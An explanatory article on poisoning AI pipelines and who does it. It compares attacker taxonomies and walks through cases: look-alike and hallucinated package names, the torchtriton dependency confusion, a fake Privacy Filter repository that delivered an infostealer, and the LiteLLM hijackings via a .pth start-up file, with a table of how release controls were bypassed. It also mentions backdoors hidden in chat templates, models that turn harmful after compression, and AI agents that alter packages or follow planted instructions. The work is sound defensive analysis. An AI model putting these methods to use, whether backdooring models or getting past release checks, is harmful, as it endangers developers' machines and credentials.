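# Who poisons AI systems, and why changes outside the model weights pass routine checks

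## The files an AI pipeline depends on and the people who can change them

A working AI system is a collection of files. The best known hold the weights, the billions of learned numbers that training produces. Others hold the training data, the software packages that the training program imports, the code that reads the weights into memory, the settings, and the components that convert a user's text into numbers and back. An artifact is any file that an AI pipeline loads or produces. The surrounding artifacts are those needed to train or run the model, other than the weights and the training data.

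Poisoning means tampering with an artifact so that the model, or the machine running it, does what an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. These attacks targeted training data. Developers now build language-model systems largely from other people's components, and Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that the word "poisoning" alone is no longer specific enough for defenders, since the target could be pretraining data, a retrieval database, a tool description or the evaluation benchmark itself.

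### One open model, from web page to running service

Suppose a developer trains a chat model and publishes its weights, and a small company downloads them to run a customer-support assistant.

A model is first trained on text scraped from the web. In principle, anyone who can publish a web page can add to the training data, although most such people cannot know whether a given crawl will include their page. Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The training data is too large for anyone to read in full. One estimate they cite is that a 520-billion-parameter model should be trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After this first round, developers train the model on smaller collections of example conversations and human ratings. They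 often hire outside firms to label this data, and MITRE D3FEND's *Data*, an entry in a public knowledge base of attacks and defences, describes how an attacker can poison a private dataset by altering the labels at such a firm.

The developer's engineers write part of the training program and import the rest as open-source packages from a registry such as PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. A package's maintainers can change it, and a stranger can register a new package under any unused name. The engineers control the program with a configuration file, which contains settings for the training program or, later, the loader, such as which data to read, how large a network to build, and how fast to adjust the weights. Anyone who can commit changes to the project can usually edit this file.

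Training can take weeks, so the program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state that lets a crashed run resume. Engineers and automated jobs with access to the storage can overwrite these checkpoints. Many are saved in pickle, a Python format for storing objects, and opening a pickle file can run code that someone has placed inside it.

When training ends, the developer uploads a folder to a hub, a public site for downloading models, typically Hugging Face. The folder contains the weights, often in a format that, unlike pickle, holds only numbers and no code. It also contains a configuration file, which lists the number and size of the network's layers, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces that a language model reads and turns the model's output back into text. A chat template, which is a small program, formats each conversation before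 the model reads it, for instance by marking where the operator's instructions stop and the user's message starts. Some developers add their own Python code for designs that the standard libraries do not support. Anyone with a write credential for the developer's account can replace any of these other files without changing the weights.

Instead of that folder, many people download a GGUF file, which packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template together and is a common format for running models on one's own computer. The person who made the conversion is often a volunteer with no connection to the developer, and could have changed anything in the package. Converters usually store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and this step can also hide an attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model looks benign at full precision but becomes harmful after a widely used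 compression method.

At the support company, code called a loader builds the running model from files on disk. It reads the configuration file, constructs an empty network of the right shape, copies in the weights, and attaches the tokenizer and the template. The company's engineers then add their own settings, such as the standing instructions that precede every customer's question. The people with write access at this last stage are the company's staff, its contractors, and whoever maintains the serving software.

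The answers customers get depend on every file in the pipeline. Two services can run identical weights and answer differently because their templates or loaders differ. A chat template can even carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. That condition, often a phrase, is called the trigger, and what the attack does once triggered is called the payload.

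### Changed behaviour and infected machines

People use "poisoning" for two very different outcomes. In one, the model behaves differently. Vassilev and colleagues mention coding assistants made to suggest insecure code, and trigger phrases that switch off a model's safeguards. In the other, loading the artifact infects the machine with malware, which may steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency, while any model in the artifact still works as advertised. MITRE D3FEND groups both under malicious data, which may be poisoned training data or include traditional malware.

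A malware infection differs from a changed model in whether the harm depends on the model's output. An infection can start as soon as someone installs an infected package or opens an infected file, even if nobody ever uses the model. A changed model causes harm only when people or other programs act on its answers.

Many reported cases of AI poisoning are malware infections. The "malicious model" in a headline is often a password stealer packaged as something AI developers are likely to open, and its maker may know nothing about machine learning. Such cases are poor evidence that anyone has changed how a model thinks or answers. An infection can lead to such a change, though, because malware on a training server can let whoever controls it rewrite the data, code and checkpoints stored there.

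### Position, skill, knowledge and motive

Four attributes are enough to compare attackers: position, skill and resources, knowledge of the target, and motive. Position is what the attacker can write to, such as a web page, a package, a publishing account or a training cluster. Skill and resources cover expertise, money, time and helpers.

Whether someone can poison an AI system depends mostly on their position. A mediocre engineer with commit rights to the training configuration can already change it, while a brilliant outsider has to earn or steal write access first.

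Vassilev and colleagues use a standard classification of attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, including the training data and architecture, black-box attackers have little or none, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere in between. For attacks on the files around the model, knowing the checks is probably more useful than knowing the architecture. An attacker who knows that the release team verifies only the weights has a good reason to change other files instead. The white-box definition covers this kind of knowledge because it includes attackers who know which defences the target has.

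An attacker's motive is hard to observe and an unreliable basis for a defence, but it helps predict which outcome the attacker will pursue. An attacker stealing passwords wants to infect a machine and has no use for a subtly altered model, while one who wants to discredit a product or bias its answers on one topic has to change how the product behaves.

### How NIST, MITRE and RAND classify attackers

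NIST sorts attackers by capability. For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- control of training data;
- control of the model's parameters;
- control of testing data, the inputs that the finished model receives;
- control of source code;
- query access, the ability to send inputs and see the results;
- "label limit", which is really a restriction: it marks attackers who can add training samples but cannot choose their labels.

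The list for generative AI is shorter, with four capabilities: training data control, model control, query access, and resource control. Resource control is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will take in at run time.

The second list omits source code control, which NIST defines as the ability to modify the code of the learning algorithm, including third-party libraries. The omission is odd because language models depend on such libraries at least as heavily as image classifiers do. Neither list has an entry for configuration files, tokenizers or chat templates. Model control does not cover them because it means power over the parameters, and resource control concerns content that arrives while the model is running.

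Vassilev and colleagues call the ordinary software supply chain a critical risk but leave it out of scope to concentrate on attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based properties of machine learning. A malicious loader doesn't exploit those properties, so it falls outside that scope. Their lists of attacker capabilities also omit money and skill and don't separate insiders from outsiders, although they warn that undetectable backdoors, if practical, would make it more important to guard against insiders throughout the supply chain.

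Natanzi and Tang fill some of this gap. Their supply-chain adversary can tamper with tokenizers, packages and plug-ins, and they list malicious loaders among the typical attacks. They treat the insider separately, as someone with privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings. The insider attacks they list are data theft, unsafe policy changes, abuse of logs and the blocking of rollbacks, but they don't include an employee quietly editing the training code.

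MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its main supply-chain entry, which MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* reproduces, covers hardware, data and its annotations, the AI software stack, and the model itself. insidejob's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, a third-party copy, lists six sub-techniques. Two neighbouring entries describe how attackers exploit users' trust. In a "rug pull", according to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, the attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases the malicious version as an update, because users tend to examine a dependency most closely when they first consider it. In "reputation inflation", according to PromptRiskDB, another copy of the catalogue, attackers build trust before the malicious release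 by using accounts with a real project history and collecting real downloads.

These entries describe attack techniques but not the attacker's budget, skill level or motive. ATLAS also files supply-chain compromise under "initial access", the stage at which an attacker first gets in. That category suits an outsider who publishes a fake package, but it makes little sense for an employee who already has access. A tampered settings file or chat template doesn't clearly fit any of the four parts that the main entry names, so an analyst would have to classify it as software or model.

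The research organisation RAND instead ranks attackers by resources, using five levels of operational capacity (OC) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
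| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals; also insiders, with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
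| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The figures are useful, but they come from a RAND study that covers only the stealing, copying or mimicking of model weights. RAND put protecting a model's integrity outside the study's scope and left training-data poisoning off its list of attack methods because it considered poisoning unlikely to help a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do discuss poisoning, as a way to make a model leak its developer's secrets.

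Ranking attackers on a single scale also hides what access they already have. OC3 groups a lone insider with ten professionals who have a million dollars, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. This grouping suits tampering poorly, because an employee who can already edit the training configuration needs no budget, and the measures that keep ten outside professionals away from the file don't stop the person whose job is to change it.

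In RAND's study, the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply-chain attacks, including the poisoning of open-source machine-learning components, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, even amateurs. They thought hardware tampering was substantially harder for the two lowest levels. They were rating ways to steal know-how, but the software finding probably also applies to poisoning AI systems, because planting a malicious package takes much the same work whatever its purpose.

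Sorting attackers first by position gives five types. The skill column below is a rough judgement of the least skill that could work, using RAND's levels where they fit. A subtle or lasting attack takes more skill. The AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, doesn't fit well in the last column, which covers motive, because a program that alters a package to finish its task has no motive in the sense that a thief does.

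| Attacker | Position | Minimum skill | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike publisher | A new package or model of their own, under a name close to a popular one | About OC1: a free account and basic programming | Money, from stolen credentials or computing power |
| Hijacker of a trusted name | An existing package, account or model name that users already rely on | OC1 or OC2 if a password has leaked or a name has lapsed; more against a well-guarded account | Money or espionage |
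| Outside contributor of training data | Web pages, public datasets, labels or ratings that a developer collects | Very little to insert text; some machine-learning knowledge to make a trigger reliable | Promotion, protest, sabotage or covert influence over answers |
| Insider | Training code, configuration files, checkpoints, release and deployment settings | The ordinary skills of the job | Grievance, bribery, extortion or conviction |
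| AI agent | Whatever files, accounts and tools its operator has connected | No human attacker needed; the agent must be able to edit files or run commands | None in the ordinary sense: an assigned task, or instructions that an outsider planted in its input |

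## Outsiders who publish look-alike packages and models

The look-alike publisher has the weakest starting position of the five attackers, since nobody has given them access to the target's files. They open a free account on a registry or hub, choose a name people will mistake for one they trust (which takes most of the effort), copy the real project's description, make the copy look popular, and wait for someone to install it. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that neither site reviews a newcomer's first upload.

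### Misspelled names and plausible ones

Typosquatting means publishing under a name that differs from a popular one by a small typo. A developer who mistypes the popular name in an install command gets the attacker's package. William Bengston of the software company HashiCorp registered thousands of such names on PyPI to keep attackers from taking them. His harmless packages drew over 540,000 downloads in a couple of years, according to IQT's *Bewear Python typosquatting is about more than typos*.

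IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, reviewed 40 documented name attacks on PyPI. Eleven imitated one of the site's 50 most downloaded packages, which makes sense because people mistype popular names more often. But many of the fake names weren't typing errors. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) reports that only 18 of 40 past cases on PyPI, probably the same 40, were within two edits of the real name, where an edit drops, adds or changes one letter. The rest only had to sound right. An attacker might add "tools" or "python" to a well-known name, and a developer who has never seen the real package has no reason to doubt it.

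Spelling distance is a poor warning sign now that the registries are so crowded. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Churilov checked 104 names that did not belong to any real package, and 81 were within two edits of a name on a registry.

Model hubs make imitation easier in one respect. A PyPI name has a single part, while a Hugging Face name has an owner and a model, as *TypoSmart* (2025) notes. Two owners can use the same model name, so an attacker can copy it exactly and has to imitate only the owner. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI supply chain attacks on Hugging Face* reports that repositories from an organisation called facebook-llama, a name that suggests Meta's Llama models, ran code that users had not asked for. Hugging Face lets organisations verify their identity by proving control of a web domain. However, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging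 Face* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations were verified, so a lack of verification was almost no help in spotting an impostor.

### Dependency confusion

In dependency confusion, a developer types the correct package name but gets an outsider's package. Many organisations keep some packages on their own index rather than the public registry. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name on the public registry, the installer may choose that one instead. Churilov credits a 2021 disclosure by the researcher Birsan with showing that this works against companies' internal packages.

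The best-known AI case hit PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, at the end of 2022. PyTorch's "nightly" builds, early versions for people who want the newest features, depended on a package called torchtriton that the project served from its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python package index. Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* quotes the PyTorch team's explanation that PyPI takes precedence, so pip, the standard Python installer, fetched the malicious version. PyTorch (2022) told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall it at once.

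The fake package gathered system information and files and sent them out through encrypted DNS queries, the lookups a computer uses to find an internet address. Its creator later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* (2023) records that PyTorch's first steps included renaming and removing the dependency.

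Dependency confusion also lets an outsider target a particular organisation by using the name of one of its internal packages, which the attacker might learn from a leaked configuration file. Typosquatting doesn't allow this, because a misspelling of a popular package catches anyone who mistypes the name.

### Names that language models invent

Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. Normally the install command fails and the developer looks for the right package. In slopsquatting, an attacker asks popular models for code, notes which non-existent packages they name, and registers malicious packages under those names. A developer who later gets the same suggestion and trusts it will install the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025, but the idea is older.

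In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Lasso, reported that models kept telling users to install "huggingface-cli", although PyPI had no package by that name. He uploaded an empty package under that name and another under a nonsense name. Nobody would install the nonsense package on purpose, so he used its downloads to estimate how much traffic came from automated scanners. After three months, he reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli. He also found the faulty install instruction in the README (introductory file) of an Alibaba research project.

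The test showed that people will install a package under a name that models invent, but it's weaker evidence that the models caused the downloads. The genuine Hugging Face software provides a command called huggingface-cli, so a person could guess the package's name without AI. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* says the source of the downloads is unclear and puts their number at more than 15,000, half of Lanyado's figure.

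Lanyado also put tens of thousands of "how to" questions to four models and got invented packages at rates from 22% for GPT-3.5 to 65% for Gemini Pro. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, ran a larger and more systematic test. They took popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and had a language model write more coding tasks from the descriptions of the 5,000 most popular packages in Python and in JavaScript. They used these prompts to collect 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. Altogether the models invented 205,474 different names. Spracklen and colleagues say that Lanyado's initial estimate was five times higher than their findings. His choice of questions may explain part of the gap, since he kept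 those likely to prompt a package recommendation.

An attacker benefits from registering an invented package name only if models will produce it again for someone else. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'*, a summary of press coverage of the study, reports that 43% of invented packages recurred across multiple queries.

The strongest models have not improved much since then. Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for the better commercial models in 2024. The large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could catch users of several companies'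 products. An attacker couldn't register all 104, because the registries block some names and a few fall within a namespace reserved for an existing organisation.

Small models, which people can run on a laptop, invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models without defences. Qwen-1.5b produced the most package names, 100,896, of which 48,330 were invented.

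Churilov followed 2,282 invented names and found that 25 of them, about 1%, were registered within six months. One carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and some of these may belong to defenders or researchers, who also reserve names. Because the list of 104 shared names had become public by accident, Churilov could also compare published names with unpublished ones, and found no sign that publication attracted registrations. But the groups were small, and the test could have detected only a rise from about 1% to more than 10%.

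*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small local models wrongly suggested already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or look-alikes. A developer who checks only that a package exists would therefore accept many bad suggestions. The finding is compatible with Churilov's much lower figure of 1%, which covers only names that nobody had registered when the model produced them. *Names Can Hurt* also counts a suggestion as an error when it leads to a dubious existing package. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

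It's hard to say how many of those 23 were slopsquatting. More than half of the 104 shared names are one edit away from a real package, so an ordinary typosquatter could have chosen them without using a language model. Researchers have shown that the attack is feasible and have found at least one malicious registration of an invented name, but there is still no evidence of many victims.

### The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

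In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and redacts personal information in text. On 7 May HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls this typosquatting, although the attack didn't depend on users mistyping a name. The attacker kept the model's name and put it under a plausible owner.

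The attacker had also copied OpenAI's model card, the description page for a model on a hub, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS. Developers often have to run a setup script before using a new model, so the request would not have seemed strange.

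The script, loader.py, opened with decoy code that built a dummy model and printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested a routine file integrity check. The function actually fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of sight through PowerShell, the Windows command tool. The command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's built-in antivirus program to ignore a file it was about to download, then downloaded and launched that file. On Linux and macOS, the PowerShell step failed and loader.py hid the error.

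The thief's program was thus never in the repository. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attackers could switch to a different program by editing the text snippet, without changing anything on Hugging Face. Someone who examined the repository would have found a suspicious script but could not have learned from the files alone what it would later install.

The program at the end of the chain was an infostealer, malware that collects data attackers can sell or use to log in elsewhere. It took saved browser passwords and cookies, Discord login tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the recovery phrases that unlock them, and the stored settings of file-transfer programs. It also captured screenshots. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it. Changing passwords isn't enough, because a thief can use a stolen session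 cookie to get into an account that is already logged in, even one protected by a second factor.

Before Hugging Face removed the repository, it reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made up of a first name, a surname and three digits; 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and four digits; and only 10 fitted neither pattern.

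Some of the same suspicious accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious loaders on 24 April. The repositories' names borrowed from models people were likely to search for, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The attacker, or a group sharing the same tools, had evidently tried several lures before one reached the top of the list.

It is less clear who ran the campaign. One of its servers had also distributed a program that contacted infrastructure from an earlier npm attack. That attack delivered ValleyRAT, remote-control malware that The Hacker News links to a Chinese hacking group known as Silver Fox. HiddenLayer calls the campaigns only "possibly linked", and that caution seems right because shared infrastructure is weak evidence that the same attacker ran both.

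### Why one cheap upload can pay

Stolen credentials have a large market. Infosecurity Magazine cites data from KELA, a threat-intelligence company, on at least 347 million credentials that infostealers took from about 3.9 million machines, or roughly 89 per machine. Developers' computers may be worth more than average to a thief because they often hold keys to cloud accounts, company servers and code repositories.

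Publishing look-alike packages and models costs almost nothing. Accounts and uploads are free, attackers can reuse the same loader under any number of names, and they don't have to seek out victims. Churilov estimates that a slopsquatter would need only about $1,160 in model fees to survey several models for invented package names, an expense a typosquatter can skip.

An attacker who publishes look-alike packages or models can profit even with a very low success rate. HiddenLayer does not report how many machines the fake Privacy Filter infected. If it infected one machine for every thousand recorded downloads, that would be 244 machines and, at KELA's average, about 22,000 credentials. One well-filled cryptocurrency wallet could pay for the whole operation, and the attacker keeps whatever was stolen before the hub takes the repository down.

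The technique alone doesn't reveal the uploader's motive. Spracklen and colleagues list a campaign by the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea, among the notable cases of package confusion. Bengston registered misspelled names to protect people, and Lanyado registered an invented name to run an experiment. All of these uploads would look much the same on a registry's list of new packages.

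### Counting look-alikes, downloads and victims

News reports about malicious models tend to rely on large numbers, and the numbers often mean less than they seem to.

Hugging Face is often said to host 1,574 potentially malicious look-alike models. The figure comes from a 2025 study by Ningyuan Li and four colleagues at Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and identified these 1,574 as possible squatting. They found suspicious or harmful characteristics in 10.4% of them, or about 164. For the other roughly 90%, they reported only that the name resembled a famous model's. Many of these may be honest, since volunteers who convert or adapt a model usually keep most of its name.

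The same team identified 625 squatting datasets, and 42.2% of those they sampled showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Among 127,011 organisations, 302 had look-alike names, and 4.8% of these, about 15, showed explicit malicious intent. The method could also miss attacks, because it compared models only with the top 100. It would probably have missed a fake version of a newly released model, such as Privacy Filter.

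Download counts are a worse measure of harm. Attackers can inflate them, as they almost certainly did in May 2026. Security scanners and mirror sites also download packages automatically, and a company's build server may fetch the same package many times a day for a single team. Lanyado tried to subtract this traffic using his nonsense package, but the correction is rough because scanners may download a package more often if its name resembles a well-known product. Bengston's count of 540,000 downloads may be inflated for the same reasons.

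Installing a malicious Python package may be enough to infect a computer, but the fake Privacy Filter harmed only people who downloaded it and then ran the script on Windows. Even if the 244,000 reported downloads had all been real, the count would have overstated the number of victims.

Companies that sell protection against these attacks, including HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Lasso, report most of the cases. They have an interest in making the threat look large, though this doesn't make their findings false. HiddenLayer published the fingerprints of the malicious files and the addresses of the servers, which other researchers can check far more easily than a total number of cases. Hugging Face also confirmed that the repository broke its rules.

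Totals also depend on what is counted. In one paper, Spracklen and colleagues cite 245,000 malicious packages of all kinds discovered in open-source repositories in 2023 alone. They also cite a little over 1,200 documented package-confusion attacks, which exploit confusing names, over six years.

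## Attackers who take over a trusted package, account or model name

An attacker who takes over a trusted name doesn't need the victim to choose the wrong name, as a look-alike publisher does. The victim asks for the package or model they have used for years, spells it correctly, and gets the attacker's file. Checking the name's spelling or the project's age and popularity doesn't help, because the name is correct and the real project earned its age and popularity. The attack also reaches build servers that automatically install the newest version of a package. Typosquatting seldom reaches them, because the install command stored on a server contains no typing errors.

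The attack works because the file behind a name on a registry or hub can change while the name stays the same. An attacker can gain control of the name by stealing a maintainer's publishing credentials, breaking into the build system that packages and uploads each release, or registering the name after its owner has given it up.

In an early AI case, attackers hijacked Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images, in December 2024. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 installed a cryptocurrency-mining program on users' machines, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*. The company removed both and released a clean version, but removing a bad release doesn't stop an attacker who can still publish, and users soon reported malicious code in 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

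### Re-registering an abandoned model name

The easiest takeover requires no break-in, because anyone can register the name of a Hugging Face account after its owner deletes the account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this method Model Namespace Reuse.

Unit 42 explains the attack with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images:

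1. Clinics and software projects write the name DentalAI/toothfAIry into their code.
2. DentalAI deletes its organisation from Hugging Face. The model disappears, and programs that request it get an error.
3. An attacker registers a new organisation called DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry.
4. The programs start working again, now with the attacker's files.

Users at least have a warning here, because their software breaks for a while. A change of ownership can remove that warning. Suppose a second company buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and then deletes the old organisation. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so users' software keeps working and they have no reason to update their code. If an attacker then registers the old name and recreates the model there, the attacker's copy takes priority over the redirect, and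 the software starts loading it without any interruption.

Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers found that Vertex AI still offered models whose owners' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model with code that opened a connection back to their own server. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, a confined environment with limited permissions. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry. The researchers removed the malicious code after each test.

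Google had marked the models it offered with a green tick to show it had verified that they could be deployed, but the tick evidently didn't guarantee that the same person still owned the name. Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have vanished and blocks those models from being deployed. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

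These tests prove that the method works, but they don't show that criminals have used it. It takes about as little skill as publishing a look-alike, since the attacker needs only a free account and a list of deleted owners. Its main limit is that the attacker can take only names that happen to be available.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM, March 2026

The best-documented hijacking of an AI package began with Trivy, a non-AI tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically on their build servers, which also hold the credentials for publishing new releases.

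In late February 2026 someone using the handle MegaGame10418 exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's build system and stole an access token, according to the security company Trend Micro. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but this took several days and Aqua didn't revoke all the old ones at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's admission that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials.

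On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used Aqua's credentials to alter Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made step that other projects include in their builds. Projects usually request a version of such a step by its tag, a label attached to one state of the code. Anyone with sufficient access can move a tag to different code. By Trend Micro's count, the group moved 76 of 77 tags to malicious code. Projects that relied on those tags then ran a credential stealer the next time they built their software, even though they had changed nothing. On 23 March the group attacked tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

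LiteLLM, an open-source Python library maintained by BerriAI, came next. It lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway for all their staff's requests to AI models. A machine running LiteLLM therefore often holds keys for several AI services, along with passwords for databases and cloud accounts. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

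In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM says it believes the compromise started with Trivy, which its build system used, and that stolen credentials let the attacker publish packages. The exact path of the leak is less certain than the dates. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, add that the team and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00 UTC.

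The attacker uploaded the packages directly, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process, and the public source code on GitHub stayed clean. Someone could have read every line of that source on 24 March and found nothing wrong, because pip installed a package with different code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* calls this divergence the critical detail of the case. LiteLLM later compared the published files of its earlier releases with the matching source and did not find the same problem.

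The attacker also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, an analysis for the company Boost Security, reports that the attacker used the account to suppress the disclosure, deface repositories and make 70 private BerriAI repositories public. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a log by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, records that someone closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. Users who looked for help there would have had trouble learning that the package was compromised.

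### The .pth start-up file

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the attacker hid the malicious code in a gateway file, so it ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. Version 1.82.8 also contained a malicious file, litellm_init.pth, which ran whenever Python started.

A .pth (path configuration) file normally lists extra folders where Python should look for packages. Python reads these files every time it starts and executes any line that begins with an import command, so a file that looks like a list of folders can run a program. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the code could run without any program importing LiteLLM. A data scientist who had installed 1.82.8 and then used Python for an unrelated spreadsheet would have started the stealer.

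The attack came to light quickly because Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed that his computer had run out of memory shortly after Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the failure to a mistake by the attacker. The hidden code launched a second copy of Python. That copy read the same .pth file and launched a third, and so on until the machine froze. Without this mistake, the packages might have stayed up for days.

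The stealer collected cloud credentials, server login keys, database passwords and environment variables, where programs often keep API keys. It encrypted this data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, which resembled LiteLLM's real address.

### Whom 40 minutes of exposure reached

At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM would receive about 88,000 downloads in forty minutes if they came at an even rate. Many of those would have been for older versions, but automated builds often request the newest.

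Anyone who had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had asked for one exact version, didn't receive the malicious release. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of the program and everything it needs, was also unaffected. Its build listed exact versions of its dependencies in a requirements file and did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. Some people who had never chosen to install LiteLLM did receive the malicious release, because another package they used, such as an AI agent framework, fetched the latest version.

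Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* says that credentials from hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines may have leaked, but that research groups disagree considerably about the scale. A company whose domain appears in the archive has reason to replace its passwords, but its appearance there doesn't prove that anyone used them to get in.

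### The second LiteLLM compromise, October 2026

Seven months later, on 21 October 2026, another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, was available on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. This time the official Docker images also contained the malware. Anyone who requested the image labelled "latest" between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC received the malicious version.

LiteLLM had done a good deal of work in between. It hired Veria Labs to audit its gateway, started paying outsiders who reported vulnerabilities, and rebuilt its release process. It had also adopted trusted publishing, under which PyPI accepts uploads from a project's designated build workflow instead of from anyone who holds a password or token. Most of these controls would have stopped or hindered an attacker with a stolen PyPI token, as in March. But in October the attacker took over the release process itself. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*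 describes how, drawing on the company's first account:

| Control in place by October | How the attacker got past it |
|---|---|
| Protection against unauthorised changes to the release code | A stolen token belonged to an owner of the GitHub organisation, who could switch the protection off |
| Approval before a release | The attacker approved it with a second engineer's token |
| Releases only from an account tied to one office laptop | The team had temporarily widened release rights that week so that two engineers could ship daily fixes |
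| Trusted publishing and signed images | The genuine workflow published and signed the malicious build |

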